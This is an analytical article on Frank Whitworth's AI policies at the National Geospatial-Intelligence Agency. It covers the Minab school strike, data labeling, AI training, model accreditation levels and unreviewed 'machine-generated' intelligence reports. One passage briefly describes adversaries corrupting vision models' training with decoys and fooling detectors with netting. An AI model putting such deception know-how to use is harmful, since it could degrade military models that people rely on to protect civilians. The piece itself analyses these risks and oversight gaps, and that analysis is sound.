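Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the officials' conduct doesn't fit automation bias, because they overrode the software's warnings rather than trusting it too much.

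### Who has answered for Minab?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that US forces used AI tools to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Whitworth described this arrangement in 2024, in which software helps and people decide, but it did not protect the school.

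Checking several overlapping sources, as Whitworth demands, might have protected the school. Current satellite images showed a school at the site, and the school had had an online presence for years. Either source should have cast doubt on the label.

The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including verifying that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for reform and accountability in the US military. Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and officers who believed they were striking a naval building did not intend to hit a school. A military can therefore break the rule on precautions without anyone being guilty of a crime. A commander who is said to be accountable may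 then receive a reprimand, lose a promotion or face no penalty.

The public can't yet tell which it will be. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Whitworth's principle depends on someone outside the chain of command being able to see who decided what.

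NGA's role is unclear. It still administered the Maven Smart System on the day of the strike. The order moving the system to another office came nine days later. According to *US Held Responsible for Strike on Iranian Girls’ School in Minab*, on the minor news site buzb.uz, the New York Times reported that investigators were also reviewing NGA's work on satellite images. The outdated label existed throughout Whitworth's time as director, but it was in another agency's database, and these reports do not link him to the error.

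Whitworth made his main public statements on responsibility for targeting while in office. *Frank Whitworth III Named Satellogic President* (Smith, 2026) reports the September 2026 announcement of his promotion at Satellogic and does not discuss targeting.

### The same mistake without AI

Minab resembles a failure from long before Maven. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's current address, although the embassy had moved there three years earlier. Some of the maps came from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which became NGA in 2003. President Bill Clinton apologized to China.

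So removing AI from targeting would not prevent this kind of error, and the right software might catch some cases. People would need a long time to compare old and new images of every building on a list of 1,000 targets, but a model could do it overnight and flag any site with a new fence or entrance. NGA already looks for such changes in its warning work. Someone would still have to take the time to check the flagged sites before the strike. If CNN's sources are right, officials had a chance to check before the Minab strike but didn't.

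## How did Whitworth propose to make AI output trustworthy?

Whitworth wanted checks in place long before a commander saw a target. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that NGA's responsibility was to "set standards and enforce them" by certifying people and accrediting models. He also tried to control the quality of the images used to train models and the reports sent to readers.

### Labels and the people who make them

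A computer-vision model learns from objects that people have marked in images, so it can learn their mistakes. An analyst who records that an airfield has four fighters, two more than last week, has made a structured observation. A colleague can find it years later, but it doesn't show a model which pixels are fighters. For that, someone has to outline each aircraft in the image and pick its type from a fixed list. If the labeler overlooks one, training pushes the model slightly toward treating that shape as background. If two labelers give the same vehicle different names, the model has no consistent answer to learn.

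At the Defense Writers Group session, Whitworth called labeling "an additional tax" on analysts' time. He hoped it would one day be part of ordinary analysis, but until then NGA would pay a contractor to do it.

The contract, called Sequoia, has a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years, according to NGA (2024), which asked for bids on 30 September 2024. Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort* compared the planned spending with one estimate of worldwide spending on labeling two years earlier, $800 million. That estimate covers a single year, while Sequoia's ceiling, spread evenly over seven years, comes to about $101 million a year, or an eighth of the estimate.

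NGA awarded the contract in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, then a five-year-old startup (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). The work covers several parts of NGA and other defense and intelligence programs, including NGA Maven (GovConWire, *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service*). In August 2026 the company teamed up with Seekr, another AI firm, to expand the labeling (Edwards, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, 2026). By the end of October it had 150 employees in Virginia, according to Newsroom America. Spending at the contract's ceiling would come to more than $670,000 a year for each of them, so either NGA is ordering much less than the contract allows or people elsewhere do much of the work. The company's growth is not evidence that the labels are accurate or have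 improved any model.

Paying a contractor also fits poorly with Whitworth's view of who should teach the models. Around mid-2023, someone asked him whether NGA should encourage early retirement for staff who weren't comfortable with AI. He said this was "about the fastest meeting I've ever had". He wanted people with 20 to 40 years of experience because they could teach a model the nuances of the work. But if contractors draw most of the outlines, veterans can pass on their knowledge to the model only by writing the labeling instructions or reviewing the results. Whitworth did not explain how NGA would arrange this.

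He also counted on veterans to notice deception. An adversary can corrupt what a model learns, for instance by leaving decoys in the open for months so that labelers mark them as real. It can also fool a finished model, perhaps with netting that breaks up a vehicle's outline.

Veteran analysts are most likely to notice these tricks, and have the model recalibrated, at sites they know. Whitworth said analysts typically look at the same places and see at once when something is unusual, so they could notice that a model had missed a launcher at a familiar base. But a model is mainly useful for searching places where nobody is looking, and if it misses a launcher there, no analyst has a reason to open the image.

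### A course, a pledge and a hiring rule

NGA's course for people who work with AI is called GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT. Whitworth said in a podcast with the Washington AI Network (2023), an AI policy forum, that everyone who touched AI code would need the certification. NGA (2024) says it held pilot classes in April and May 2024 and planned to open the course to anyone in the wider GEOINT community who codes or uses AI tools. The course covers developers' problems separately from users' problems.

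Whitworth said the course teaches four principles from the law of armed conflict: humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. It ends with a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. When a reporter asked what "responsible" meant, he said the code and its outcomes should stay "principled", and pointed to Defense Department guidance and President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but Whitworth was still promoting the course that May.

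The training could lead a developer who has studied distinction to test whether a model confuses ambulances with army trucks, or lead a user to ask for a second source. The pledge adds little, since people can sign it sincerely and still misread an image. Whitworth offered no evidence that people who had taken the course caught more errors.

Whitworth also thought that machines could check people. On the podcast he imagined analysts who had worked for 18 hours in a crisis, and called the model a "digital apprentice" that could double-check them for tiredness or bias. The argument is stronger for tiredness, because a model doesn't get tired but will probably learn any bias shared by all the people who labeled its training data.

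Since Whitworth left, NGA has begun requiring every new hire to prove some ability with AI and data management, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate operations director, said in June 2026. Existing staff must also take training in both, according to Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). It is unclear how much of this training is GREAT.

The agency is rebuilding after the Trump administration's staff cuts in 2025. Its website lists a workforce of about 14,500, compared with the nearly 16,000 Whitworth cited in 2024. But he also cited 14,500 in December 2023, so the higher and lower figures may count different groups. It is also unclear how many of those who left were veteran analysts.

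Bredenkamp, his successor, told Congress in April 2026 that the volume of NGA's incoming data would more than triple by fiscal 2032. If the workforce stays the same size, each analyst will be responsible for over three times as much data and will have to rely more on the models. An NGA deputy director of human development has expressed fear that employees will depend on AI so much that their skills will atrophy. That loss of skill would undermine Whitworth's plan more than any shortage of AI training. His veteran analysts learned to read images without a model's help, and analysts who have always started from a model's detections may not learn to tell when those detections are wrong.

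Whitworth was less worried about morale. He said in Via Satellite's *Show Daily 2025 Day 2 Issue* (2025) that people might assume his staff feared being replaced by models, but he expected staff and models to work as a team. According to CyberScoop, NGA's personnel officials have since named anxiety about job losses as one of their main challenges.

### Four levels of accreditation

On 30 August 2024, Whitworth announced a pilot called the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM (pronounced "A-Game"). It would evaluate "the methodology and robustness" of how a program develops and tests its models. He hoped it would set an example for the Defense Department and the other intelligence agencies. The pilot would cover both traditional computer vision and generative AI for images, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*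 (2024).

Whitworth would not say whether NGA would force companies to take part. But he expected any model that supported a formal GEOINT judgment, such as calling an identification "confirmed" or "probable", to be accredited. The trade outlet SpaceNews reported that many specifics were still undecided. When a reporter asked who would do the scoring, Whitworth said NGA would set the standards and work out such details with his superiors.

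By November he could describe four levels.

| Level | What reviewers examine | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation, staff certification and the training regimen | Whether the training images were good |
| 2 | The data used to build the model | Whether the model learned the right lessons from it |
| 3 | The model's outputs compared with its inputs | Whether it works as well in conditions the test left out |
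| 4 | He did not say, and did not expect to reach it for a while | Unknown |

The third column is an inference from his descriptions. Whitworth said the levels concerned a model's quality, not its autonomy, so passing doesn't give a model permission to act alone.

Whitworth said he had based the scheme on collateral damage estimation, the method US planners use to judge whether a strike may harm civilians. Planners begin with a simple check, such as whether any civilian building is within reach of the blast. If there is none, they can stop. Otherwise they move up a level and examine the strike more closely, perhaps considering a smaller weapon or a different angle of attack. A strike reaches the top level only if they could not clear it at the lower ones, and it may then need a more senior officer's approval.

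A model moves up a level in AGAIM by passing, so a high level is a good sign, whereas in collateral damage estimation it is a warning. An officer used to that older method could easily misread "level three". The methods also differ in scope. Planners estimate the damage from one strike with a particular weapon at a particular place, while AGAIM reviewers accredit a model that people may later use anywhere, and Maven's models have done much worse in jungle than on dusty ground.

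In his May 2025 keynote, Whitworth announced that NGA had accredited its first two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by another intelligence agency or partner. NGA had also set criteria for its own model card, a document in which AI developers describe a model's purpose, training data, test results and likely failures. He did not list the contents of NGA's card or say which level the two models had reached, so "accredited" could mean that reviewers had approved the paperwork or that they had compared the models' output with real images.

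Two models in nine months was slow for an agency that was adding models quickly. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that a year later, NGA was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day "computer vision model accreditation campaign". The article doesn't mention AGAIM, but the campaign looks like its next stage. Companies that pass could have an advantage in winning government contracts, an incentive that the voluntary pilot lacked.

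### What a pass is worth

Whitworth wanted accreditation to be "swift and repeatable", unlike an authority to operate, the security approval that government software needs before it can run on a network. That approval can take many months. He wanted a faster process because accreditation should let people outside headquarters build their own models. If it takes too long, they may use models that nobody has reviewed.

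Even 90 days may be too long for some of them. In the same keynote, Whitworth praised a tool called GAMBLER that lets soldiers train a model for a particular need in hours or days. A unit that needs a model this week can't wait for a review of it, which is a good argument for reviewing methods instead. Developers retrain models all the time, so a test result soon goes out of date, but a sound procedure for labeling, training and testing can carry over to the next version. The early levels of AGAIM make sense as a way to approve a team and its procedures.

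They can't replace a measurement of how often the model is right. One such measurement is precision, the share of a model's detections that are correct. Even at 99 percent precision, a million detections contain 10,000 false ones. The false ones look like the rest, so people would have to check all one million to find every error.

A model that is 99 percent precise in a test can be far less precise in use. Suppose it finds 90 percent of a certain kind of missile launcher and wrongly marks one in every 1,000 other vehicles as a launcher. In a test with 1,000 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, it makes 900 correct detections and 10 false ones, so its precision is about 99 percent. Then someone runs it over a region with 10 launchers and a million other vehicles. It makes nine correct detections and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is below 1 percent. Its precision fell only because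 launchers are much rarer in the region than they were in the test.

Level three could expose this problem if targets were as rare in the test images as in the real world. A commander would therefore need to know the model's level and also how reviewers tested it, including the terrain and weather. Whitworth gave no test results for the two accredited models, and NGA doesn't appear to have published any since. The agency could share any results with cleared users and Congress without making them public.

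Another weakness is that the standards have limited independence. NGA describes its primary goal as producing increasingly accurate data and AI models, and it also develops the standards for them. One of the first two models it accredited was in use in its own flagship program. When NGA named Mark Munsell its chief AI officer, it put him in charge of coordinating its AI projects as well as AGAIM and GREAT. It later created a separate post for a director of AI standards, according to ExecutiveGov. This could make the standards more independent of the projects if the director can refuse a model that the agency's leaders want.

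NGA has a good claim to write the standards because it holds the classified images needed for a realistic test and employs people who know what is in them. But another body could run the tests, using NGA's images and holding NGA's models to the same pass marks as everyone else's. The inspectors general's 2024 inquiry covered Maven's integration into NGA rather than the accuracy of accredited models.

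Level two is harder to apply to newer models. Whitworth designed the scheme around models trained on images that NGA or its contractors had labeled, so reviewers could inspect the data. NGA is now moving toward multimodal models, which combine images with text and other data. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that it had neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier models from scratch, so it will depend on the companies that do. Those companies usually keep their training data secret, and there is far too much of it for reviewers to read. NGA will therefore have to rely more on testing these models' output.

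### "No human hands"

At the 2025 AI+ Expo, a technology conference in Washington, Whitworth revealed that NGA was circulating intelligence reports that no person had worked on. Each carried the label "machine-generated GEOINT", according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. He suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely. He said that combat commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know how a report had been made so that they could ask more questions.

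The label has a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image, sent out the report, or both. Software fills in the matrix from information in the product. NGA would not release a picture of the template or its full text.

These reports are hard to reconcile with what Whitworth said about people and machines working as a team. In the same talk he called for "humility" about AI, and said that a model might need a human to double-check it in situations like targeting, warning and safety of navigation. He always summed up NGA's entire mission as those three tasks. Perhaps he meant that machines could handle routine reports, such as a daily count of aircraft at an airfield, where an error would do little harm and may be corrected using the next image. But he did not say which reports went out unchecked, and he mentioned the president as a possible reader.

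People labeled images and refined the model used for such reports, but that doesn't mean anyone looked at the image in question. If NGA's analysts don't check it, that job falls to the reader, even if the report is labeled, and the reader usually has less time than an analyst and much less training in reading images.

The label is useful because a reader who knows that nobody checked a report can ask someone to do so before acting on it. The label shows how NGA made the report, but from the details Whitworth gave, a reader could not tell whether the model behind it is nearly always correct or wrong a third of the time. Readers who see the label every morning may also stop noticing it, and it can be lost when a staff officer copies a location from the report into a briefing.

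Whitworth had already found a better way to warn readers about doubtful photographs from social media, which could mislead policymakers or provoke violence. On the 2023 podcast, he said that the NGA team that checks these photographs gives each one, at his request, a score from one (inconsistent with the facts) to five (everything seems to check out). He said readers enjoyed having that hint. A machine-generated report could include something similar, such as the model's accreditation level and its precision in comparable terrain.
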